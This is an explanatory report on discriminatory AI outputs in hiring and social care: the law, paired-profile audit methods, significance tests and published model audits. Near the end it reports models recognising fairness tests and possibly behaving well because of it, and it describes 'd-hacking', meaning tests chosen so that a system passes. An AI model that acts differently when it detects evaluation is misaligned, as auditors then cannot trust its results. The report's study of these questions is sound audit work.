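# Discriminatory outputs of AI systems in institutions, and the policies meant to prevent them

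## What is a discriminatory AI output, and how does it reach an institution's decisions?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. Employers, hospitals, councils, schools and courts use it to score applicants, summarise case files, draft letters and answer questions from the public. The text usually comes from a large language model (an LLM, or simply a model), a system trained on very large amounts of writing. A discriminatory output treats or describes people worse because of a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The term also covers outputs that contribute to unjustified differences between groups, even if no single output looks objectionable.

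### How a name can change an answer

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next given the words so far, adds one, and repeats. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares this in *What is a foundation model?* (2023) to the suggestions a phone offers while its owner types a message. The estimates come from patterns in the training text. If that text more often puts "nurse" near "she" and "engineer" near "he", the model learns the association along with the grammar. A request may contain an identity cue, a detail such as a name, pronoun or club membership from which a reader or model may infer a protected characteristic. The cue can shift the estimates for every word that follows.

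Developers train this raw "base" model further, on curated examples and on judgements of its answers, partly to reduce biased replies. This post-training has mixed results. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed models through successive stages of this training and measured how often they inferred that a person in a given occupation was a woman. Each stage raised the odds of that inference across occupations, to between 2.3 and 3.1 times those of the base model, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs are male or female persisted.

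Hiring experiments have had similar results. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared base models with post-trained models of the same architecture. Demographic effects were small in the base models and far larger in the post-trained ones, which favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found a smaller shift on race and sex, with post-trained models roughly 1.1 to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants. It also found a consistent shift against older applicants.

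One possible explanation is overcorrection. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), in which every detected gender bias favoured women, hypothesises that a model trained not to disadvantage marginalised groups may favour them instead. This alone would not explain the penalties on disabled and older applicants, but it could if the training addressed some groups much more thoroughly than others. *AI Alignment Amplifies* does trace its uneven results partly to the unequal representation of marginalised groups in training data. An institution choosing a model therefore cannot tell from a developer's fairness efforts which groups the model now favours or disadvantages.

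### Outputs that allocate and outputs that describe

Some outputs, such as scores, rankings of applicants, diagnoses and recommendations to refuse a loan, determine or largely determine what people receive. Others, such as summaries, reference letters and chatbot replies, describe or address people. Researchers distinguish the harms in a similar way. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines allocational harm as the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services. Representational harm occurs when a text refers to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity, and it often contributes to allocational harm.

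In social care, a discriminatory output can affect decisions because councils allocate care according to need and staff read about need in written records. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took records of 617 older people from a London council, produced a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both. This method, called a paired-profile audit, compares a model's outputs for two cases that are identical except for identity cues. Google's Gemma played down women's needs. It described one man as having a "complex medical history" and needing a high level of care, but its summary of the otherwise identical woman only listed the topics her notes covered. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the male and female versions. Both models date from 2024. Rickman did not observe any care decisions, so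 it remains an inference, though a reasonable one, that the wording affects how many hours of care people receive.

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, simulated how AI summaries of résumés could bias hiring decisions. They generated 250 résumés without names, then attached stereotypically White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names to each. Small LLMs summarised the résumés, and another LLM, acting as the hiring manager, used the summaries to decide whom to interview. With summaries from one model, Llama-2-7B, the simulated manager selected White candidates at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic ones, although the underlying résumés were the same. When the researchers hid the names from the summariser and showed them only to the manager, the bias fell markedly, so most of it had come from the wording of the summaries. A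 human manager might respond differently, and the researchers present the experiment as an illustration of a plausible scenario.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law approaches discrimination through two doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a model might give the same CV seven out of ten under the name Daniel but five under Danielle, and the employer might use that score to shortlist candidates. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice produces an unjustified difference between groups. For example, a tool might ignore sex but mark down anyone with a career gap of more than a year. More women than men have such gaps, so fewer women would reach the interview stage. Zollo and colleagues explain that the employer may defend the practice on business grounds but must drop the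 tool if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same objective.

The British and EU counterparts of the American categories are direct and indirect discrimination. Under section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably "because of a protected characteristic". Under section 19, indirect discrimination is applying a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone when it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The match with American law is close but not exact. For example, British law allows an organisation to justify even direct discrimination if the characteristic is age.

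EU law makes the same distinction. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) sets out the law's definition of direct discrimination, which compares how one person fares with how another does or would fare in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effects, not on anyone's intention, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains. Both works add that the ban on indirect discrimination is not a clear and easily applicable rule, and *Fairness in Agreement* places it closer to a standard. A manager can learn from it which result to avoid, but has to work out which acts would avoid it.

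### Why a summary fits the doctrines awkwardly

Discrimination law is easiest to apply to a decision, such as whom to interview, because a court can count how many people in each group were chosen. Zollo and colleagues argue that existing law applies directly if an LLM picks the interviewees. If the LLM instead writes a paragraph that a manager reads before picking them, its output does not correspond to any decision that the law covers.

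There is also no agreed way to measure whether a paragraph is worse. In the résumé experiment, every model looked fair on ROUGE, a standard score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference version. The groups' scores differed by no more than 0.02, so a company relying on ROUGE could have deployed Llama-2-7B believing it was fair. Whether a description amounts to less favourable treatment also depends on what its reader is deciding. In Rickman's test, Gemma's summaries were more negative in tone about men than about women. That would count against men in a reference letter, but it probably helps them in a care record, where worse health makes a stronger claim to care.

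*Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a legal paper, argues that a disparate impact claim requires an identifiable practice that produces the disparity, and that generative AI offers "no equivalent target". That seems too strong when an institution uses the AI. If a council writes all its assessments with one tool, using the tool is itself a practice, and the British phrase "provision, criterion or practice" looks broad enough to cover it. It would be harder for a claimant to prove that the summaries caused the disadvantage, rather than the original conversation, the social worker or the budget.

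### From developer to the person affected

Following a single case-note summary makes it clearer how hard that proof would be. A developer is the organisation that builds a model or an AI product, and a deployer is the institution that uses an AI system in its own work. Often a vendor sells the deployer a product built on someone else's model.

In a public description from December 2025, Newcastle City Council explains how its social care workers use Magic Notes, a product of the company Beam. A worker records a conversation with a resident on a council device, and the audio goes to Magic Notes. Speech-recognition software transcribes it, and an OpenAI model drafts a summary. The worker checks and edits the draft, then pastes it into the council's case management system as the official note. The council states that Magic Notes does not automate decisions, but also that its outputs "inform"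 care planning, assessments and follow-up actions, so a descriptive output becomes evidence for allocating care.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (OpenAI) | Its own training data and test results | The model |
| Vendor (Beam) | Its prompts; recordings, transcripts and drafts until it deletes them | Prompts, templates, choice of model |
| Deployer (the council) | Final records; the vendor's accuracy figures | Whether to use the tool; staff training and rules for review |
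| Staff member | Transcript and draft for their own cases | Any word of the draft before it enters the record |
| Person affected | A notice that recording is taking place; their record, on request | Can object to recording and ask for factual corrections |

The draft also depends on instructions that the worker never sees. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write standing instructions, known as system prompts, which take precedence over what a user types. Deployers and other companies then add their own layers, and most parties see only the layer they wrote. In its tests of six commercial models and 50 demographic groups, the models' descriptions showed more bias when the demographic information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A council can ask for some say in these instructions. Camden Council's *Full Data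 Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), written for its own trial of Magic Notes, records that the summaries follow built-in prompts agreed with the council.

The organisations and people in this chain differ in what they know and what they can change. OpenAI can retrain the model, but under Camden's arrangement Microsoft's cloud service runs it and stores neither transcript nor summary. The council knows its residents but cannot retrain the model. The worker can rewrite every sentence but sees one resident at a time, and Rickman discovered Gemma's treatment of women only by comparing male and female versions of the same notes. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports on Ada Lovelace Institute research with social workers and buyers in 17 local authorities. Some workers spent a few minutes checking an output and others spent hours. Parker suggests that low-level but persistent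 gender bias may be harder for them to spot than plain inaccuracy. The councils buying these tools have no detailed comparison of how they perform on bias. In 2025, 85 authorities were using the same transcription tool, so a fault in a single product can affect many records.

The resident has the least influence. Camden's assessment confirms that residents have a right to correct factual errors, but not professional opinions. A woman whose note says "medical history" where a man's would say "complex medical history" has no factual error to correct. The right to object is also uncertain. The assessment predicts that practitioners will generally not agree to objections, but Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes*, a web page for residents, promises that staff will not use the tool if anyone objects at the start of a meeting.

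The two councils also differ in how far their paperwork addresses possible discrimination. Newcastle lists unfair outcomes as a risk, particularly for people with strong accents or atypical language, and cites staff checks and Beam's reported transcription accuracy of 98% as safeguards. Even with an average that high, accuracy could be much lower for a small group of speakers. Camden's table of five risks includes inaccuracy and unfamiliar languages but not bias, although a separate AI assessment accompanied it.

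### Commitments, duties and rules

Policies meant to prevent such outcomes vary in how much they require of people. A general commitment states a value or aim but doesn't specify any action. For the case notes above, it might be "We use AI note-taking tools fairly and with respect for every resident," which is too general for anyone to show that a particular social worker had broken it.

A procedural duty requires a process, such as testing, reviewing or documenting, but doesn't restrict the tool's output. Such a duty might read, "The service manager must test the tool's summaries for differences by sex, race, age and disability every six months and record the results." An inspector can ask to see the results, but a manager who records a large difference and keeps using the tool unchanged has still complied.

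A behavioural rule states who must or must not do what, and in which situation, so that an outsider can check compliance. For example, "Before pasting a draft into the case record, the social worker must compare it with the transcript and add any diagnosis or care need that the draft omits." An auditor needs both the transcript and the record to check this, and in Newcastle, Beam deletes its copies within 120 days. The rule would catch many of Gemma's omissions but few of its differences in tone.

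Published guidance often mixes the three. The New Zealand Government's *Bias, discrimination, fairness, equity and GenAI*, written for public agencies, tells them to commit to fairness and then to "Check all GenAI results". It makes the second instruction more concrete in an example scenario, where staff who use AI-sourced information to decide whom to prioritise for support should ask an expert or members of the community concerned, and cross-check with official sources. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), MHCLG, the British ministry responsible for councils, describes a note-taking tool it is building. The ministry plans continuous automated tests for bias across protected characteristics, which is a process. It is also designing the tool so that no AI-generated text reaches a case record without an officer's review. That is close to a behavioural rule, but it doesn't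 specify what the officer must look for, so an officer could satisfy it by glancing at the draft and clicking "approve".

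## How can an institution test whether its AI's outputs discriminate?

A paired-profile audit lets staff compare drafts, which they can't do when they check one at a time. Economists developed most of the method before language models existed, by sending employers job applications from fictitious people.

### Fictitious job applicants

Hiring records alone rarely show whether an employer discriminates. If a firm interviews fewer Black applicants, the reason might be something on their résumés that the firm saw and the researcher did not. Some researchers tried to avoid this problem by sending matched pairs of actors to interviews, but the actors in each pair still differed from each other, and they knew the study's purpose.

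In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They gave half the résumés a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the others, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because the researchers had assigned the names at random, they could attribute the gap to the names.

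Bertrand and Mullainathan took possible names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records, because many people did not associate them with that race. The same check matters for an AI audit, because a cue that the model does not associate with a group will produce no gap in its outputs, however biased the model is.

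For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, in pairs with one Black and one White name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An institution that pools its AI's results across departments or job types could miss biases that cancel out in the same way.

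The researchers also used graduation dates to indicate age and membership of an LGBTQ school club to indicate sexual orientation, since a name does not convey these traits. Some other applicants listed an academic or political club, so the researchers could separate a reaction to the LGBTQ club from a reaction to clubs in general.

In one respect a model is easier to test than an employer. An employer who receives the same résumé under two names may notice, so field researchers vary the content and rely on random assignment to even it out. A model that handles each request in a fresh session keeps no memory of the last one, so a tester can submit the same document twice and change only the name. The audit has five steps:

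1. Decide which output to test and which groups to compare, and write both down before running anything.
2. Collect realistic cases and remove every identity cue.
3. Copy each case, and give one copy a cue for group A and the other a cue for group B. Use many names per group, so that a reaction to one name does not pass for a reaction to the group.
4. Submit each copy in its own session, with the prompt and settings that staff use.
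5. Count the pairs in which the two outputs differ, and in which direction.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They created pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real job postings and told each model to act as a hiring manager, answering only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero.

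### Counting the pairs that differ

The simplest result of an audit is the gap between the two groups' selection rates, in percentage points:

gap = (share of A profiles selected − share of B profiles selected) × 100

Suppose an employer runs 1,000 pairs of CVs through a screening model and gets these (invented) results:

| | B selected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A selected** | 500 pairs | 60 pairs |
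| **A rejected** | 30 pairs | 410 pairs |

The model selects 560 of the A profiles (56%) and 530 of the B profiles (53%), a gap of 3 percentage points. In 910 of the pairs, it treats both copies alike. The whole gap comes from the other 90 pairs, where the model selects only the A copy in 60 and only the B copy in 30.

Could that split be luck? If the names made no difference, each of the 90 pairs would be as likely to favour B as A, like a series of coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* for the number of pairs that favour only A and *c* for the number that favour only B, Gao and colleagues give the formula as:

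χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here that is (30 − 1)² / 90, or about 9.3. Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more cautious. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, in about 5% of audits, and a value of 9.3 or more in about 0.2%.

A high value does not mean a large gap, because the statistic also grows with the number of pairs. With 200 pairs, 12 favouring A and 6 favouring B, the gap would again be 3 points but the statistic only 1.4, which is quite compatible with luck. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs. It favoured only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. That gap is just 2.12 points, but the formula gives a statistic of about 186. (The newer models in the same audit showed either no significant racial gap or one in the opposite direction.)

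An institution should therefore work out how many pairs it needs before it starts. If about 9% of pairs split, as in the invented example, a standard calculation shows that it needs roughly 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, and about 7,000 for a 1-point gap. Those figures assume that the pairs are independent. Submitting 50 CVs under 20 pairs of names each makes 1,000 pairs, but a quirk in one CV then affects all 20 of its pairs, and the result looks more certain than it is. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so they recalculated their margins of error by treating each posting, rather than each pair, as the unit.

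### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long used a different test, which divides one of the two rates by the other. The rule is part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparate impact. In its guidance document *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, discussed how such assessments may apply to selection tools that use AI.

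In the invented audit the ratio is 53 / 56, or about 0.95, so the model passes the four-fifths rule even though McNemar's test finds a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. A small audit could give the opposite result. Suppose a model reviews only 20 pairs and selects ten A profiles and seven B profiles, with four pairs favouring A and one favouring B. The ratio would be 0.70, which fails the rule, but McNemar's statistic would be only 0.8, so the difference could easily be luck.

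| Results | Selection rates | Gap (points) | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 1,000 pairs | 56% and 53% | 3.0 | 0.95 | Passes | Yes |
| Invented, 20 pairs | 50% and 35% | 15.0 | 0.70 | Fails | No |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% and 6.45% | 3.2 | 0.67 | Fails | Yes |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% and 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 | Passes | Yes |

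The tests give different results because they measure different things. The ratio measures the size of a difference relative to the selection rate, regardless of the number of cases. McNemar's test measures how hard the difference is to explain by chance, so a large enough audit will flag even a trivial one. The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the decision is. A gap of 3 percentage points is minor when a tool accepts more than half of applicants, but if it accepts 8% of one group and 5% of another, the second group's chances are more than a third lower. An institution needs both figures and needs to decide in advance how large a gap it will tolerate.

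More fundamentally, a paired audit and the four-fifths rule detect different kinds of discrimination. A paired audit tests for disparate treatment, since the two copies of a CV differ only in the identity cue. The four-fifths rule is meant for real applicants, whose CVs differ in many ways, so it can detect disparate impact. A tool that ignores names but marks down every career gap would pass a paired audit, because both copies have the same gap. To find that problem, the employer would have to compare outcomes among its actual applicants, which requires knowing their sex, race or age.

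The four-fifths rule is also losing its official standing. In a June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on legal questions, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the change was projected to take effect in January 2027 and that the EEOC had said it would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.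 Employers will probably keep calculating the ratio, since they still need to measure the size of a disparity and no obvious replacement exists.

### Comparing free text

Paragraphs are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers, and a model may word a summary differently each time even if the name stays the same. To compare texts, testers mostly count words in chosen categories, score the sentiment (how positive the wording is), or check which facts each text leaves out.

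Zollo and colleagues used word categories and sentiment in their experiment with résumé summaries, which concerned a job as a social worker. They looked for keywords that suggest reliability or emotional intelligence, since a social worker needs both, and they also compared sentiment and length. They print one pair in full, written by a small model called Qwen-2 from the same résumé under two names:

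| | John Harris | Diego Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (overlap with a reference summary) | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length | 1,009 | 733 |
| Emotional intelligence keywords | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability keywords | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated manager's decision | Interview | No interview |

Hernandez scored better on ROUGE but worse on almost every other measure. Reading the summaries side by side reveals differences that the scores don't capture. Harris's summary gives his two job titles and mentions his work with homeless people. Hernandez's gives no job titles and refers only to "underserved populations", although it credits him with a "proven track record", which Harris's does not.

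One such pair proves little. The researchers chose it as an illustration, from the least fair of their models, and on another run Qwen-2 might have dropped Harris's job titles instead. A tester needs to know how much the summaries vary even when the group stays the same. One way to measure this is to run each case under two names from the same group. A difference between groups is evidence of bias only if it clearly exceeds this background variation.

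For many institutions, checking for omitted facts is the most useful of the three methods because its results can be counted. In social care, a tester could list the diagnoses and care needs in each set of notes, then record "yes" or "no" for whether the summary of each copy mentions them. McNemar's test works as before, as long as the tester allows for several facts coming from one record. This check would have exposed many of the omissions that Rickman found in Gemma's summaries of women's records. It takes more work than a sentiment score, since someone who knows the job has to decide which facts matter. It can also miss cases where a summary mentions a fact but weakens it, as when "cannot wash without help" becomes "has some help with washing".

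Software can apply word counts and sentiment scores to thousands of texts, but the meaning of the results depends on the decision that follows, as the contrast between a care record and a reference letter showed. There are also many possible measures, and a tester who tries 20 of them at the usual 5% threshold can expect about one to show a "significant" difference by chance. A tester who wants the system to pass can instead report only the measures that show no difference. It is safer to choose the measures beforehand, based on what readers will use the text for.

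### Four ways to pass a test unfairly

Zollo and colleagues use the term "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, for settling on a test that a system passes even though it discriminates in use. Their four experiments from 2024 each show a different way this can happen, whether or not it is deliberate. The models they used are now old and mostly small, so the scores are outdated, but the argument about the tests still applies.

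Their résumé experiment shows that a measure with little connection to the decision can hide a less discriminatory model. Llama-2-7B, whose summaries led to the 5% gap in simulated interviews, had the best average ROUGE score of the five models tested. Gemma-2-2B's summaries led to a gap below 2%, and it also did better on sentiment, length and the two keyword measures. An employer who checked only ROUGE could have claimed in good faith that there was no less discriminatory alternative of the kind relevant under American law, when checking the other measures could have revealed one.

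Another experiment concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, often by having another model write the provocations. The researchers had seven models write 1,000 question templates each, inserted "women" into them, and measured how often four chatbots gave toxic replies. Across all seven sets combined, Llama3-8B clearly gave toxic replies most often, but on the questions written by Mistral-7B alone, it appeared to give them least often. A developer could reasonably have chosen to use only Mistral-7B and drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers recommend using several red-teaming methods together and publishing the prompts and code so that others can repeat the test.

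The length of the conversation also affected the results. Most tests send a model one message and score one reply, but people who use a chatbot for homework or health questions tend to ask several things in a row. The researchers placed zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or medicine before a hostile question about gay people. When the hostile question was asked alone, the smaller Gemma-2-2B looked more discriminatory than Gemma-2-9B. After some ordinary conversation, the larger model was consistently worse.

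The last experiment varied the "guidance scale", a setting that users of image generators control. The researchers raised it step by step from 3 to 13 while asking Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women, and a separate program scored how sexualised each picture was. At 3, the groups scored about the same. From 7 upwards, Latina women scored far higher than the others, whose scores hardly moved. A developer that tested only at the low setting would have missed this difference. Text models have comparable settings, such as temperature, so a product that runs at a higher temperature may behave differently from the same model tested at zero.

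American federal guidance at the time called for agencies to test AI under conditions close to real use. Zollo and colleagues point out that the guidance did not explain how to do this, and that methods for doing it barely existed. A developer could meet the requirement with almost any of the tests above.

### A large audit that found no clear bias

In a later experiment, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested the same concern on current models. They started from a study of charitable aid in which models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of those groups when ranking requests side by side. If that were true in general, an institution could get the audit result it wanted by choosing whether to have the model rate or rank.

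The researchers used 12 fictitious cases each for hiring, lending and medical triage. They submitted every case under 40 names chosen to suggest a race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and a sex. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each model rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked cases in groups of four, with ties allowed. The researchers sent 40,726 requests in all.

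Some of the ranking groups were transparent, with one application appearing four times under names associated with different races. Others were disguised so that no single request looked like a test of bias. These contained four applications of different quality. The researchers rotated the names so that, over many groups, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, which allowed a fair comparison across the full set.

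The researchers did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and female names against male names, in three domains and three formats. About two of these would normally look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold, and none of the 36 met it. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, for example, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, on an average selection rate of 56%.

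#### What the null result excludes

A test that finds no disparity is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, the researchers added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and tried to recover them. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that small.

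Their stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. The researchers used the effect sizes reported in the aid study, 0.090 points on the rating scale and 0.067 positions in the ranking. The data rule out a rating difference that large in all three domains. In hiring, they also rule out a ranking penalty that large for Black names, but only after the researchers added 12,000 more ranked applications to make the estimate precise enough. In lending and triage, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

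On the five-point scale, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White ones in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. Neither difference met the strict threshold, but four of the five models favored Black names in hiring. A small advantage for Black names in ratings seems quite likely. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring difference almost disappeared, though they describe that check as exploratory.

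The experiment did not test for several kinds of bias. Its only cue was names, and a model may react differently to dialect, a photograph or an explicit statement of race. It also did not cover age, disability or free text. The prompts were a few lines long, while a commercial product may add pages of instructions. The experiment let models give equal ranks, which the original aid study did not, so part of the reversal may come from forcing a model to choose between equals. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as proof that any system in use is fair.

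#### Models that recognise the test

In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. In their own words, the models described 89% of the transparent rankings as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised rankings and none of the single applications.

The wording of this question also affected the answers. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose it for every transparent ranking and for 70% of the disguised ones. But the list had evidently suggested the answer, because the models also chose it for 74% of disguised rankings in which all the names came from the same group and there was no bias to test for.

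A model may behave well because it has recognised a test. In the transparent rankings, the models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. They did the same when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those rankings bias tests just as often. Four identical applications deserve a tie, but they also look like a test. Either could explain the ties, so they are evidence of neither fairness nor concealment. Submitting identical cases one at a time, as in the five steps above, is better than putting them side by side because it makes the test much less obvious.

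#### Effects of the audit's own design

List order had the largest effect in the disguised rankings. Candidates who appeared first gained 0.11 positions. In standardised units, that is 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that order matters more. If an audit always lists group A first, this effect would look like bias in favour of group A. In ordinary use, groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet may benefit if an employer submits applicants in alphabetical order.

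The researchers also came close to reporting a false result. When they reworded the instructions on a smaller set of hiring cases, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, far more than any other difference in the experiment. A scheduling error had attached Black names to weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Any institution that tests only part of its cases, or drops some along the way, could make the same mistake without noticing.

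### What a defensible test needs

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit needs several question formats, a planted disparity and a check that each group received equally strong cases. Planting a disparity takes little effort. Before the tester analyses the results, a colleague alters a known number of outputs to disadvantage one group, and the tester sees whether the analysis detects the disparity. If it does not, finding no discrimination in the real outputs is weak evidence that there is none.

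The institution should also test the tool as its staff use it, running the actual product with the vendor's prompts and the usual settings on cases like those staff handle. If staff ask follow-up questions, the test should include them. A council that buys a note-taking tool can submit paired transcripts and compare the resulting notes, even though it cannot see the model's training data. It needs the vendor's help mainly to learn when the model or prompt has changed, since earlier results may not hold for the new version.

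Before the test, the institution should write down the groups, the measure, the number of pairs and the largest gap it will accept. Afterwards it should report the gap with its confidence interval. Reporting "no significant difference" is not enough, because a test with very few pairs will nearly always find none. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the 3-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.9 points. An employer would therefore know that the tool exceeds a limit of 1 point, but could not yet be sure whether it exceeds a limit of 4 points.

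A policy that only requires staff to "test for bias" leaves these choices to the person running the test, who may well want the tool to pass. A more demanding rule for a council's note-taking tool could read: "Every six months, and before any new model or prompt goes live, the service manager must run 800 paired records through the tool and count the care needs that each summary omits. If the omission rates for men and women differ by more than two percentage points, the manager must suspend the tool." These numbers are examples, and a council would need to justify its own. If the rule also required the council to keep the paired records and the summaries, an inspector could repeat the count.

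## What do tests of AI hiring decisions find?

Early tests of language models in hiring often reported bias against Black or female applicants. When asked whether to interview someone, most newer models either treat these applicants the same as others or slightly favour them. Tests of pay estimates, summaries or search rankings have more mixed results.

### How the direction changed

Gao and colleagues gave different generations of models the same applications so that they could compare them. In this paired-profile audit, each of the 14 models judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women.

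The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model favoured White names or men. An asterisk marks a gap that remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
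| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

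GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men. Its racial gap was about as large as the one Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names and the other six showed no reliable difference. Nine of the 12 newer models tested on gender clearly favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

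Findings of bias against Black or female applicants in early models therefore do not describe current models in general. But a gap in the other direction is also unequal treatment, and Gao and colleagues consider both unfair. If a model rejects Daniel's CV and accepts the same CV from Danielle, Daniel has lost an interview because of his sex. Most of the reversed gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 percentage points. It accepted about 25% of candidates overall, which works out to roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The ratio between those rates is just under 0.8, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

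Other audits also found models favouring women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, summarises two of them. In one, nearly all 22 models favoured female candidates across 70 professions. In the other, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

The evidence for a change between generations is weaker than it looks in the table, because only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 audit that found no detectable bias on race or gender, though they object that its résumés also differed in education and experience. They suggest that developers' post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. The comparisons of base and post-trained models described earlier support their explanation. The pattern may not extend to other groups, since post-training increased penalties on disabled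 or older applicants in some of those comparisons.

A single measure of the racial gap can also hide differences within a racial group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model, so two such effects would partly cancel out in their results.

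### What a one-word answer can miss

Gao and colleagues allowed each model to answer only "yes" or "no", and they switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but an employer is likely to want a score or an explanation as well, and may leave reasoning on. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit found no clear bias. It did find a small advantage for Black names in hiring scores, but this almost disappeared when two models could reason before answering.

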